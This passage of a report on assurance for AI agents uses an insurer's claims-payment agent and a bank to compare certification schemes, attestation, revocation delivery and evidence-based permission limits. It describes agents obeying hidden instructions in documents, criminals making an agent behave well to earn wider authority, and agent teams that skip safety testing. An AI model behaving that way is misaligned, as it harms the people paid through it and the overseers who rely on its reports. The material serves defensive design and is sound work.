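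Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, raises the more basic objection that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step, because it writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The supplier also chooses its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

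AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This argument has some merit, since an insurer has to pay claims, while a rating agency could give a bad bond a good rating without having to pay when the bond defaulted.

But the strength of the incentive depends on how much AIUC could lose. Suppose the company could earn $100,000 a year in fees and premiums from a doubtful agent that had a 2% annual chance of causing an insured loss of $2 million. The expected loss would be $40,000 a year, so certifying the agent would still be profitable. The incentive would be weaker still if the supplier bought the certificate without the insurance, if the policy excluded the kind of loss that occurred, or if AIUC passed the risk on to other insurers. The incentive also gives AIUC little reason to care about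 harm that never becomes a claim, such as hundreds of small overpayments that nobody notices.

The bank can reasonably treat the certificate as evidence that someone tested the agent for relevant weaknesses, but not as an independent judgement until someone other than AIUC accredits the auditors or repeats some of the tests.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers matters such as who is responsible for AI systems, how the organisation assesses their risks and how it corrects problems. Accredited certification bodies check whether the organisation meets the standard. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

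An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether the insurer has a working procedure for reviewing wrong payments, but not whether the claims agent makes fewer than one wrong payment in 100,000. The insurer could also replace the agent's model the next day without affecting the certificate, although a good procedure makes it more likely that someone would retest the new model. A bank that accepted the certificate as evidence about the agent would be mistaking good management for accurate payments. Zeltser recommends looking for both certificates, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation around it.

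### The six agencies' advice

The joint guidance from six cyber security agencies, which supplied the example of the compromised procurement agent, is voluntary. It advises organisations to deploy agents in stages and to keep assessing them as threats change. The US National Security Agency announced the guidance on 30 April 2026, as Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*.

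According to TechInformed, it advises operators to monitor everything an agent does, including its tool calls, memory and internal reasoning, as well as its inputs and outputs. Operators should log every change in an agent's privileges and use several independent monitoring systems to cross-check the agent's own reports. They should also require a person to approve any request to delete logs. That approval step would have stopped the employee who tried to hide the payment to Garage C, provided the employee had to go through the agent or the same approval system.

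The agencies also recommend a trusted registry of agents, and advise operators to deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it, which software can do automatically. But the registry is meant to establish an agent's identity, and an agent could stay in it long after its last behavioural test had expired. An operator would have to add its own rule to remove or restrict agents when their evidence lapses.

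### The intervals side by side

None of these schemes requires an agent's permissions to shrink automatically when evidence about it weakens or expires. The AI Act comes closest among the binding rules. It requires an operator to suspend a system that may endanger people, but only once a person has recognised the danger. FedRAMP has the clearest schedule and a public status for providers in trouble, but it lets each agency decide how to respond. The insurer and the bank would therefore have to write any automatic limits into their own contract and software.

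| Scheme | Binding or voluntary | What must be renewed or reported | Interval or trigger | Consequence of a lapse or fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems, with staggered start dates | Monitoring data; serious-incident reports; a new assessment after a substantial modification | No fixed monitoring interval; 2, 10 or 15 days for incidents | Supplier must correct, withdraw, disable or recall; operator must suspend use if there is a risk to people; possible fines |
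| California's SB 53 | Binding on developers of the largest models | Incident reports; summaries of internal risk assessments | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger; summaries about every three months | Possible fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding on similar developers from 1 January 2027 | Incident reports | 72 hours | Possible fines |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Binding on US federal agencies | Monitoring and human review of high-impact AI | Periodic, with no fixed interval | Agency must stop using the system or obtain a waiver |
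| FedRAMP | Binding on cloud providers that want the certification | Report on changes, vulnerabilities and incidents | Every three months | Public "In Remediation" status or corrective action plan; each agency decides whether to continue |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary | Technical tests; full audit | Quarterly tests; annual audit | The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers must ask for the latest test |
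| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Audit of the organisation's management system | Usually yearly surveillance and recertification every three years | The organisation can lose its certificate; the agent can keep running |
| Six-agency guidance | Voluntary | Monitoring and threat assessment | Continuous, with no fixed interval | None, though operators should deny access to unregistered agents |

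## How can one organisation check the status of another's agent?

At 2:40 p.m. the claims agent sends the bank an order to pay a garage $1,850. The agent's login works and the amount is under its $2,000 limit. But the bank can't see the insurer's payment reviews or attack tests, and a yearly certificate won't show whether the supplier changed the model this morning. Before it pays, the bank needs to know which agent and version sent the order, who vouches for that version, which claims and actions the assurance covers, and its issue and expiry dates.

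### A signed status record

The insurer could answer all of this with a status record, a short document that an assessor signs digitally. The assessor computes the signature from the document with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the assessor signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. For the claims agent, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
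|---|---|
| Agent and operator | Motor claims agent, run by the insurer |
| Version | Release 7.2, with a hash of its model name, prompt, tools and limits |
| Agent's public key | Matches the signature on the agent's orders |
| Issuer | An independent assessment firm |
| Claims | Fewer than one wrong payment in 100,000; doesn't follow hidden instructions |
| Actions | Payments to garages of up to $2,000 |
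| Conditions | Motor repair estimates, at most 7,000 a day |
| Status | Current |
| Evidence | Payment reviews up to 1 p.m. today; attack tests from Monday |
| Issued | 2 p.m. today |
| Ends | 6 p.m. today |
| Serial number | 1,204 |

These fields are an example. ETSI requires a status notice to identify the system, give the provider's name and address, state that the system conforms and cite the standards used. The bank also needs an end time and the permitted actions, which aren't on that list.

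When the order arrives, the bank's software can go through the record in five steps:

1. It checks the order's signature against the agent's public key. Without this step, somebody could attach the claims agent's good record to orders from a different agent.
2. It checks the assessment firm's signature against a list of issuers the bank trusts.
3. It confirms that the record covers a garage payment of $1,850. It also counts today's orders, because a hailstorm that pushed them above 7,000 would take the agent outside the tested conditions.
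4. It confirms that the record hasn't ended and that no record with a higher serial number has replaced it.
5. It applies the bank's own rule for agents with a current status, and pays.

The signature shows who issued the record, but the issuer may still be wrong. If the insurer signs its own record, nobody else can alter it, yet the bank has only the insurer's word that it is accurate.

### Proving which version is running

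The assessment firm can vouch for release 7.2 only if it knows that the insurer is running release 7.2. Remote attestation is a method by which one computer can show another what software it runs. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the general design for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes it as RFC 9334. One of their opening examples is a bank that refuses to transact with a system unless it knows the system is in a good state. They define three main roles:

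| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The insurer's server |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with known good values and signs a result | The assessment firm |
| Relying party | Applies its own policy to the result | The bank |

A protected component on the insurer's server measures the agent's software and signs the measurements. This component has to be separate from the agent, as a log should be, because a compromised agent could otherwise forge its own evidence.

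The result can reach the bank in two ways. In the "passport model", the insurer's server obtains a signed result from the assessment firm and shows it to any bank that asks. In the "background-check model", the server sends its evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the assessment firm and waits for a verdict. With the passport model, the bank doesn't see the evidence or have to query the assessment firm for each order, but the result may be hours old.

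Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to establish how old the evidence or the result is.

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The signer adds the time from a trusted clock | Some protected components have no clock they can trust |
| Nonce | The checker sends an unpredictable number, and the signer includes it in the signed reply | Every check needs its own exchange of messages |
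| Epoch identifier | A distributor regularly sends everyone a new identifier, and the signer includes the latest one | Messages can cross just as the identifier changes |

A nonce is a number that the bank makes up for each check. It proves that the server signed its reply after the bank sent the number, so nobody can replay yesterday's answer. Nonces suit checks that the bank starts. A passport issued at 2 p.m. can't contain a number that the bank makes up at 2:40, so passports more naturally use timestamps or epoch identifiers. Suppose a distributor sends a new identifier every ten minutes, and the bank accepts the current one and the one before it. Ignoring network delays, the bank then accepts nothing more than 20 minutes old. Several banks can share the same identifiers.

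All three methods record when the signature was made, which may be long after the evidence was collected. A server could measure its software when it starts up on Monday and sign the measurement on Friday. The status record therefore needs separate entries for when the evidence was collected and when the status was issued.

Attestation also shows only what is running, not whether it behaves well. An agent that obeys hidden instructions can still match its approved release exactly. The insurer's server cannot attest to a model that runs on another company's computers. It can show which model it requests, but only the model company could produce evidence of which model answers.

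### Four ways to deliver a change of status

Suppose the assessment firm issues the record and then, just afterwards, suspends the agent at 2:05 p.m. The bank still holds a correctly signed document that gives the status as current until 6 p.m. How soon the bank learns of the suspension depends on how the two firms have arranged delivery of status updates.

With live queries, the bank asks the assessment firm's server about each order. At 5,000 orders a day, that averages one query every 17 seconds, which the server can easily handle. The answer is seconds old when the bank pays, unless the bank reuses each answer for a while to send fewer queries.

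If the agent's credentials are short-lived, the bank doesn't need to check their status with the assessment firm. Each one expires after a few hours, and the firm stops issuing new ones if the agent loses its status. The firm can also require fresh attestation at each renewal. The IETF draft *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) covers a similar arrangement, in which an authority that issues certificates can ask for evidence containing a nonce (a value used only once).

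With a revocation list, the assessment firm regularly publishes the serial numbers of the records it has withdrawn, and the bank downloads the list. With pushed signals, the firm sends the bank a message as soon as the status changes.

| Method | Example setting | Worst-case delay | If the status service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live query | One query for each order | Seconds | The bank must stop paying or pay without an answer |
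| Short-lived credential | Records last four hours | Four hours | Payments continue until the record ends, then stop |
| Revocation list | A new list every four hours, usable for eight | Four hours, or eight if a download fails | The bank uses the old list until it ends |
| Pushed signal | Sent at once | Seconds, but no limit if a message gets lost | The bank hears nothing, which looks like good news |

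The four-hour record explains the delivery time the insurer uses to calculate how often to run its checks. In four hours the agent makes about 833 payments, worth $333,000 in total.

A shorter lifetime reduces the delay but leaves less time to repair the status service:

longest outage without a stoppage = lifetime of a record − time between renewals

If records last four hours and the assessment firm renews them every hour, payments can continue through any outage of up to three hours. With one-hour records and a renewal every 15 minutes, the limit is 45 minutes. This limit can't exceed the worst-case delay, so the firms have to balance tolerating longer outages against keeping the delay short.

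### What pushed signals cover so far

Firms already push signals to one another about people's logins. API Evangelist gives the example of a service that issues a one-hour login token and receives notice 40 minutes later that the user has lost their job. Standard login protocols give it no way to notify the other services that accept the token. In 2025 the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards, approved three specifications to fill this gap. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* describes them as the first global standards of their kind.

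The most relevant of them is the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines messages that let the receiver reduce the access of a "human or robotic" user, a device, a session or an application (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, 2025). The code library *go-caep* (2026) lists eight kinds of message, including a revoked session, a changed credential, a device that no longer complies with policy and a changed risk level.

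One of the eight, "assurance-level-change", concerns the strength of a login, although its name could be read as a change from current to weakened. In a draft of the profile, the OpenID Foundation (2023) illustrates it with a user who first logs in with a password and later adds a one-time code. None of the eight was designed to report that an agent has started to follow hidden instructions. The insurer and the bank could agree to treat "session-revoked" as suspended and a higher risk level as weakened, but another bank might read the same messages differently. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features so that different firms' software can work together, and its use cases cover only revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance.

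Like the insurer's monitor, a pushed signal needs a heartbeat, because otherwise the bank can't tell whether it has heard nothing because nothing changed or because the connection broke. The framework CAEP is built on lets a receiver request a verification message to test the connection.

### How web browsers handled the same problem

The web has needed a similar kind of status check for decades. A website's certificate is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to the site's name. If someone steals the key, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it. For many years, browsers were supposed to learn of this by downloading a revocation list or querying the authority's server.

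Both methods had problems, and one was that lists could grow suddenly. In April 2014 a bug called Heartbleed exposed the secret keys of many sites, and after the web company Cloudflare replaced its certificates, one authority's list grew from about 22 kilobytes to nearly 5 megabytes. Live queries slowed pages down and revealed to the authority which sites people visited. The queries also often failed, for example on hotel networks that block all traffic until the guest logs in.

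When a query failed, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, because refusing it would have cut users off from thousands of working sites whenever one authority's server broke down. But an attacker who can use a stolen key to impersonate a site usually controls part of the victim's network connection, and can block the query too. In 2012 Adam Langley, a security engineer at Google, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. That year Google dropped most live queries from Chrome and began sending the browser its own short list of important revocations.

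The industry also made certificates expire sooner. Browser makers and certificate authorities have agreed on these limits:

| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | 825 days |
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days |

Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, switched off its live query service in August 2025 and now offers certificates that last about six days. A thief can block a revocation check but not expiry, because the browser needs only the certificate and a clock to tell whether a certificate has expired.

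The bank should copy the reliance on expiry but use shorter lifetimes, because the claims agent makes 235,000 payments in 47 days. The bank also has a better reason than a browser to fail closed, because a garage can usually wait a few hours for its money. If the status service worked 99.9% of the time and the bank refused to pay during every outage, about 150 payments a month would be delayed. If the bank paid during outages, anyone who had taken control of the agent would have a reason to attack the status service as well.

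One-hour records combined with pushed signals seem the best fit. The bank would normally hear of a change within seconds, and if a message were lost, it could rely on an outdated status for an hour at most. A three-day outage would still delay 15,000 payments, and the insurer would call the bank to demand an exception. The two firms should decide in advance who may grant one.

### Registries that already exist

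The agent registries that companies launched in 2025 deal mainly with identity. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an online shop verify a shopping agent's signature, to distinguish the agent from a malicious bot. The official registry for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lists tool servers and their publishers. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID also lets a firm block agents whose activity looks risky, but it manages access to that firm's own systems.

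None of these, as launched, would have given the bank an assessment of the claims agent's error rate or its resistance to hidden text. FedRAMP's marketplace is closer in form, since any agency can look up whether a certified service is in remediation, but its entries describe cloud services rather than how an agent behaves.

### ETSI's chain of assurance

The insurer's status depends on other firms. The supplier built the agent on another company's model, and a fault in that model could undermine every claim in the record. ETSI's specification addresses this with a mechanism called nested operationalisation. The insurer's assessment can include, as one of its measurements, an automatic query to the supplier's assessment, and the supplier's can include a query to the model company's. ETSI calls the result a "chain of assurance", in which each firm attests only to its own contribution.

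Delays add up along the chain. Suppose the model company's record lasts 24 hours and those of the supplier and the insurer last four hours each. The supplier could rely on the model company's record just before it expired, and the insurer could do the same with the supplier's. The bank might then still be relying on a withdrawn model status after 32 hours, or about 6,700 payments. Requiring that no record expire later than the records it depends on would reduce the worst case to 24 hours. That is how long the model company's record lasts, and it is still too long for the bank.

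A query also returns only the other firm's verdict, based on its own thresholds. The model company might count its model as compliant because it resists hidden instructions 99% of the time, which would be a poor basis for the supplier's claim that the agent doesn't follow them. The query should return the claim and the measurement along with the status.

### When every agent has a good status

Suppose every record in the chain is current, and the bank has its own agent that screens payments for fraud. The insurer's agent leaves it to the bank to check who owns the garage's account. The bank's agent skips that check because the payment order came from an agent with a current status. The money could then go to a thief even though both agents meet every claim in their own records.

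*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a team. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No solution could do both, so the task showed which goal the agents would sacrifice. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

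With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of five Anthropic models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. In another task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A bank couldn't have predicted these results from how a model behaved on its own or how a team behaved on one task.

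Much of the gap on the sepsis task seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes a problem is someone else's job. Agents in teams less often tested the finished software on real data, and less often tried to fix the harm they found. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This is a statistical association, based on another model's reading of the transcripts, and it was weaker on the news task.

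Asking the agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system, including the right to change any agent's code, and to have the manager write a shared safety specification. The tests used only Anthropic's models. All the agents in a team also worked for one operator, whereas the insurer can't give its agent the right to change the bank's code.

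In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people, which is closer to the bank's situation. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. In each scenario, they compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

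Teams generally did worse than the single coordinator. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. These scores measure group performance, not safety, although some scenarios involved urgent patients or medication. The coordinator also saw everyone's requests, and no agent would see all the requests at both the insurer and the bank.

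The group orders contain a direct warning for pushed signals. One person in each group made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed team runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the agent had the message in front of it in only 47% to 67% of the runs, depending on the model, because it often placed the order before the message reached it. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with about 46% of plain reruns. The bank's payment software should likewise process any waiting status messages before it executes an order. (Orders that the bank accepted before the change raise a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

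Separate agents sometimes do better than a coordinator. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from about 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. But a fix that worked in one setting often failed in another. For example, putting one agent in charge helped with the computing budget but had almost no effect on the group orders.

The joint workflow therefore needs its own status record, listing the agents and versions involved and which agent performs each check. The evidence should come from tests of the whole workflow. With the bank's agreement, the insurer could plant an estimate listing an account that doesn't belong to the garage and see whether either agent stops the payment.

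Such a record would go out of date quickly. If three agents each get a new model once a month, on different dates, each combination of models lasts about ten days. The workflow could process 50,000 payments in that time, which could at best show that fewer than 6 in 100,000 are wrong. It may be possible to prove the supplier's claim of one error in 100,000 for its agent alone but not for the whole workflow. A separate safeguard, such as ordinary software that matches every account to its registered owner, would be more useful than waiting for more data.

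### Who holds the logs, and who has to share them

If a wrong payment does get through, no single firm can reconstruct what happened.

| Firm | Records it holds |
|---|---|
| Model company | Which version of the model answered each request |
| Supplier | Changes to the agent's prompt and tools; test results |
| Insurer | Estimates, the agent's actions, payment reviews |
| Assessment firm | Status records and the evidence behind them |
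| Bank | Orders, the ledger, and the status it relied on for each payment |

The bank should keep a copy of each status record it relied on. Without one, it can't later show that the agent's status was current when it paid.

NIST's Internal Report 8621 summarises its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, where participants discussed this division of records. According to ExecutiveGov, they said that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records and the ability to fix a problem, and that the way organisations buy AI may limit their access to information during an incident. Participants called for contracts with audit rights, incident notification clauses and commitments to provide evidence. MeriTalk reports that they also saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information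 in them.

For the claims agent, that information includes customers' names, addresses and accidents. The bank doesn't need any of it for an ordinary payment, which is a good argument for the passport model. After an incident, the insurer could share only the log entries for the disputed payments. ETSI's specification sets out which documents go to the provider, the assessment body, the regulator, the operator and the people affected, but has no category for a relying organisation such as the bank.

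A status record should also avoid revealing an agent's weaknesses to attackers. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can aim better if they know that a device runs a weak version of its software. Criminals could learn how to attack an agent from a status record that read "weakened: obeys white text in PDFs". The assessment firm could instead narrow the record's list of actions, for example by removing payments to new garages, and explain the reason privately to a named person at the bank.

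The bank can't rely on public reporting to learn about incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October key practices call for notifying victims and government agencies, but for sharing details with the public only "where appropriate". If the same supplier's agent pays a thief through another bank, the practices don't specifically require anyone to warn this bank.

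The contract between the insurer and the bank can cover that case. It could require a signal within minutes of any change of status, and notice within 24 hours of discovering an incident or near miss, including one at another customer of the same supplier. It could also require both firms to keep logs for at least six months, give the bank's auditor the right to inspect the insurer's evidence, and name a contact whom the bank tests every quarter. NIST plans further guidance on logging and sharing information, but the plan has no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

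These promises have to match along the whole chain. If the supplier has 72 hours to report an incident to the insurer, and the insurer has another 24 to report it to the bank, the bank may not hear about it for four days, by which time 20,000 payments may have gone through.

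## How should weakened or expired assurance limit what an agent may do?

Suppose the signal arrives on time, and at 3 p.m. the bank learns that the claims agent's status has gone from current to weakened. The next payment order arrives 17 seconds later. The two firms should have agreed long before then on a rule for how the bank's software handles that order.

### Checking permission during use

Computer systems traditionally check permission only once, such as when a user opens a file. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) sets out usage control, in which software can also check during the access and end it as soon as a check fails. For example, a system can repeatedly check whether the user's permission has been revoked, though Park and Sandhu said this was rare in practice.

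Usage control combines three kinds of check:

| Kind of check | What it examines | For the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Facts about the user and the resource | Has the agent reached its total for today? |
| Obligation | Things the user must do before or during use | Has the insurer sent this hour's payment reviews? |
| Condition | The surroundings | Is the bank's payment system under attack? |

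The result of a check can change as an agent is used. Each order's payment adds to the day's total, so the 5,000th order may fail a check that the first one passed.

A weakened assurance status would fit into usage control as another attribute of the agent. But usage control doesn't cover how to determine that status, or how much an agent with weakened assurance should still be allowed to do.

### From evidence to permissions

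Shajari, who had earlier worked on usage control for cloud computing, adds those two steps. The proposal, called assurance-conditioned continuous authorisation, keeps apart two things that a firm might record as one setting. The permission ceiling is the most the responsible party would ever allow the agent to do. The present permissions are what the evidence justifies allowing now. For the claims agent, it would work like this:

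1. The insurer's director sets the ceiling at payments to garages of up to $2,000 each. The software refuses every other kind of consequential action, including ones that nobody thought of.
2. Software records the agent's version and its surroundings, such as today's number of estimates.
3. It sets aside any evidence that has expired or doesn't apply to this version and these surroundings.
4. It works out which claims the remaining evidence supports.
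5. A written policy turns those claims into permissions. One rule might be that if the error-rate claim loses its support, a person must approve every payment above $500.
6. If the result exceeds the ceiling, the software cuts it down to the ceiling.

In symbols:

present permissions = *F*(ceiling, surroundings, eligible evidence, supported claims, policy) ≤ ceiling

Better evidence can raise the agent's limit to at most $2,000. Only the director, or someone else with that authority, can raise that maximum.

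Some rules don't depend on evidence about the agent. In Shajari's trading example, the agent loses permission to place orders when trading halts, whatever its test results. The insurer could similarly block payments to a garage that the police are investigating.

The policy can also tighten one permission without changing the others. Shajari's trading agents have five levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest: only observing, proposing actions, acting with a person's approval, acting alone within limits, and passing work to other agents. Money limits, delegation and approval requirements are set separately, so an agent can lose the right to trade alone and still analyse the market.

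### Shajari's trading tests

Shajari built the model into an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. No order could exceed $30,000. In the market conditions the evidence covered, the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself.

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The market moved outside the tested conditions | The limit fell to $1,000, and the agent lost live trading |
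| The market returned to the tested conditions | The agent regained its permissions |
| A second, more tolerant policy received the same evidence | The limit was $5,000, and the agent kept live trading |
| Someone changed the dashboard's colour theme | No permission changed |
| A different model replaced the tested one | Permissions shrank, by an amount that Shajari doesn't report |

In the first test, the model, prompt, tools and credentials all stayed the same. The evidence was still valid but no longer applied, so the agent could only propose orders for a practice account, with a person's approval. The third test shows why the bank and the insurer must agree on a policy as well as a status.

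These are the author's own regression tests, which check that software does what its designer intended, in one simulated domain. The $1,000 limit came from a policy that Shajari had written. The result therefore shows that the program follows the policy, and provides no evidence that $1,000 is a sensible figure. The tests also fed each change directly to the program, so they don't show how long a real monitor would take to notice a disrupted market. Shajari didn't compare the model with a simpler one, such as a hand-written list of events and the permissions each one removes. (Shajari also has patent applications pending in this area.)

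The colour-theme result also depends on a complete map of dependencies, as the choice of tests to rerun does.

### Earned Authority

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar scheme, which Shajari refers to as Earned Authority and calls the closest parallel. It also has a fixed ceiling on permissions. Below that ceiling, permissions can shrink at any time without evidence but can grow only with evidence. A change that reduces one permission and adds another, such as lowering a payment limit while allowing the agent to email customers, counts as growth.

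Zhang and Zhang add a second safeguard, a list of changes to the agent that leave a permission in force. After any other change, the software suspends the permission before the agent's next action, however small. The insurer might include corrections to the price list but not a new model. A monthly model update would then stop even a $50 payment until somebody issued a new permission. Under Shajari's approach, the software would instead work out which permissions the remaining evidence justified. This is less disruptive but relies more heavily on the map of dependencies.

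Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling, however it changes, if every protected action passes through the monitor, the monitor correctly bounds what each action will do, other agents working for it stay within the ceiling, and the agent can't alter the monitor. They don't prove that the permitted actions are sensible, and the paper includes no measurements.

Their most useful point is that evidence the agent can produce itself doesn't strengthen a guarantee against deliberate misuse. Suppose the claims agent starts with a $500 limit and earns a $2,000 limit after 60 days without an error. A criminal who controls the agent can make it behave well for 60 days to get the higher limit, so even on the first day the insurer can only guarantee a limit of $2,000 against criminals. The lower limit still reduces losses from honest mistakes. To get a stronger guarantee, the insurer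 must make the increase depend on something the agent can't bring about, such as an outside test or a person's signature.

The insurer should therefore base the ceiling on what it could lose if all the evidence were wrong. A ceiling of $2,000 a payment would let a criminal take $10 million in a day of 5,000 payments, so the insurer also needs a daily limit, perhaps $3 million. A hailstorm that tripled the number of estimates would use up the daily limit by noon, and the director would then have to decide whether to raise it.

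Permissions also tend to expand over time, because the basic scheme doesn't lower a limit the agent has earned while the permission lasts. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. If the claims agent paid nothing above $1,500 for a month, its limit would fall to $1,500. This reduces the losses from ordinary mistakes, but a criminal could earn the higher limit back.

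### A permission table for the claims agent

The table below is an untested example of how the insurer and the bank might set the agent's permissions for each status. Suppose that most garages have agreed to let the bank take back a mistaken payment within two days, and that one payment in five is either above $500 or goes to a garage that hasn't agreed to this.

| Status | Largest payment | Human approval | Reversibility | Delegation | Data access |
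|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | $2,000 | None | The agent may make payments that the bank can't take back | May ask other agents for prices and inspections | Open and closed claims |
| Weakened | $2,000 | Above $500, or if the bank can't take the money back | The agent acts alone only on reversible payments | May ask for prices only | Open claims |
| Expired | $2,000 | As for weakened during the first 24 hours, then every payment | The agent acts alone only on reversible payments, and only for 24 hours | None | Open claims |
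| Suspended | None | Clerks handle every claim without the agent | No actions | None | None |
| Unknown | The bank queues every order | A named person may release an urgent one | No money leaves automatically | The bank refuses orders sent through other agents | No access to the bank's records |

The table has a separate column for reversibility because the amount involved is a poor guide to harm. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which proposes rules for agents to check before each action, requires a person to confirm any irreversible action, even one that appears to comply with every rule. The table is less strict for an agent with a current status, because 5,000 confirmations a day would defeat the purpose of having the agent. The insurer could still require confirmation for the few most harmful irreversible actions, such as sending a medical report to another firm.

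When assurance weakens or expires, the agent's data access should also shrink, because nobody can take back a disclosure. An agent that has started to obey hidden instructions could leak thousands of files without making a payment, so limits on payments alone would not prevent the leak.

The delegation column is needed because suspending the claims agent would have little effect if the bank still accepted orders from a second agent acting for it. Zhang and Zhang require that an agent never have wider permissions than the agent that delegated the work to it.

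### Why expired and suspended should differ

An expired status needs only the overdue review, but a suspended one means that somebody had a reason to withdraw their assurance, and another routine review may miss that reason.

If expired and weakened assurance both stopped the agent completely, people would start working around the rule before any evidence expired. Knowing that one late review could halt 5,000 payments, the insurer would want very long freshness limits, and its clerks would feel pressure to sign off reviews they hadn't finished. Restricting the agent only mildly in both cases would be worse, because an agent known to obey hidden text could go on paying $500 at a time while a criminal sent it hundreds of estimates.

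The two values also have different implications for past payments. After a suspension, the bank should recheck recent payments and reverse any doubtful ones while it still can. An overdue review alone doesn't justify that work.

A milder rule for expired evidence creates a loophole, because an insurer that suspected a fault could avoid a suspension by delaying the review until the status expired. The table therefore allows only 24 hours before a person must approve every payment, so the insurer gains a day at most. The bank can also ask why the review was late.

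Zabolotnii's runtime contract doesn't let a good score offset a failed mandatory check, and it separates the decision to block from the decision about what to do next. If an agent is preparing a medication order and the patient's medication list is out of date, the software blocks the order, refreshes the list and tries again, and then passes the order to a qualified clinician. After other failures, it uses a different component, waits or stops. As with the old medication list, the first response to expired evidence is to refresh it.

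### What stopping costs

The bank should fail closed when it can't obtain a status, because a garage can usually wait a few hours for its money, but this reason gets weaker as the delay grows. Suppose one garage in ten keeps the customer's car until it is paid, and the insurer pays $40 a day for a rental car. Delaying one day's 5,000 payments by a day leaves 500 customers without their cars and costs the insurer $20,000. A three-day stop costs $120,000, because the first day's payments wait three days, the second day's two and the third day's one.

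A fault that makes 1% of payments wrong costs about $20,000 a day, the same as stopping the agent. A fault that makes 0.1% wrong costs about $2,000 a day, so stopping the agent for it would cost ten times what it saved. Shajari concedes that the trading study didn't measure harms such as unnecessary restrictions or disruption to legitimate work.

These figures cover only accidental errors. If a criminal controls the agent, the loss could reach the full daily total of $3 million, and stopping the agent completely costs little by comparison. The insurer's response should depend on whether it suspects an error or criminal control.

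Handing the work to people can fail too. Having a person approve all 5,000 payments, at five minutes each, would take 417 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 60 clerks. Twelve clerks would have about a minute for each payment. They would probably approve nearly everything, and the insurer would pay for human review without getting much protection from it.

Zabolotnii's contract makes review capacity one of its mandatory checks. A request for approval counts only if a qualified reviewer can answer it before the deadline. If nobody can, the action waits or stops, and the software never approves it automatically. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, likewise reduces an AI system's autonomy as soon as the team finds they can't check enough of the work. Both rules prevent careless approvals, but after a hailstorm they would delay payments when the most customers were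 waiting.

Attackers may also try to stop the agent by creating alarming evidence that makes the software repeatedly withdraw permissions. Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack. A blackmailer might block the monitor's heartbeat messages until the insurer paid. Continuing to make payments while the monitor was silent would help thieves instead. The bank can't remove both risks with a single rule, but a day's delay costs $20,000, while a day's theft could cost $3 million. It should therefore accept the risk of delay and try to make delays shorter and rarer.

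### Graded limits, tested fallbacks and grace periods

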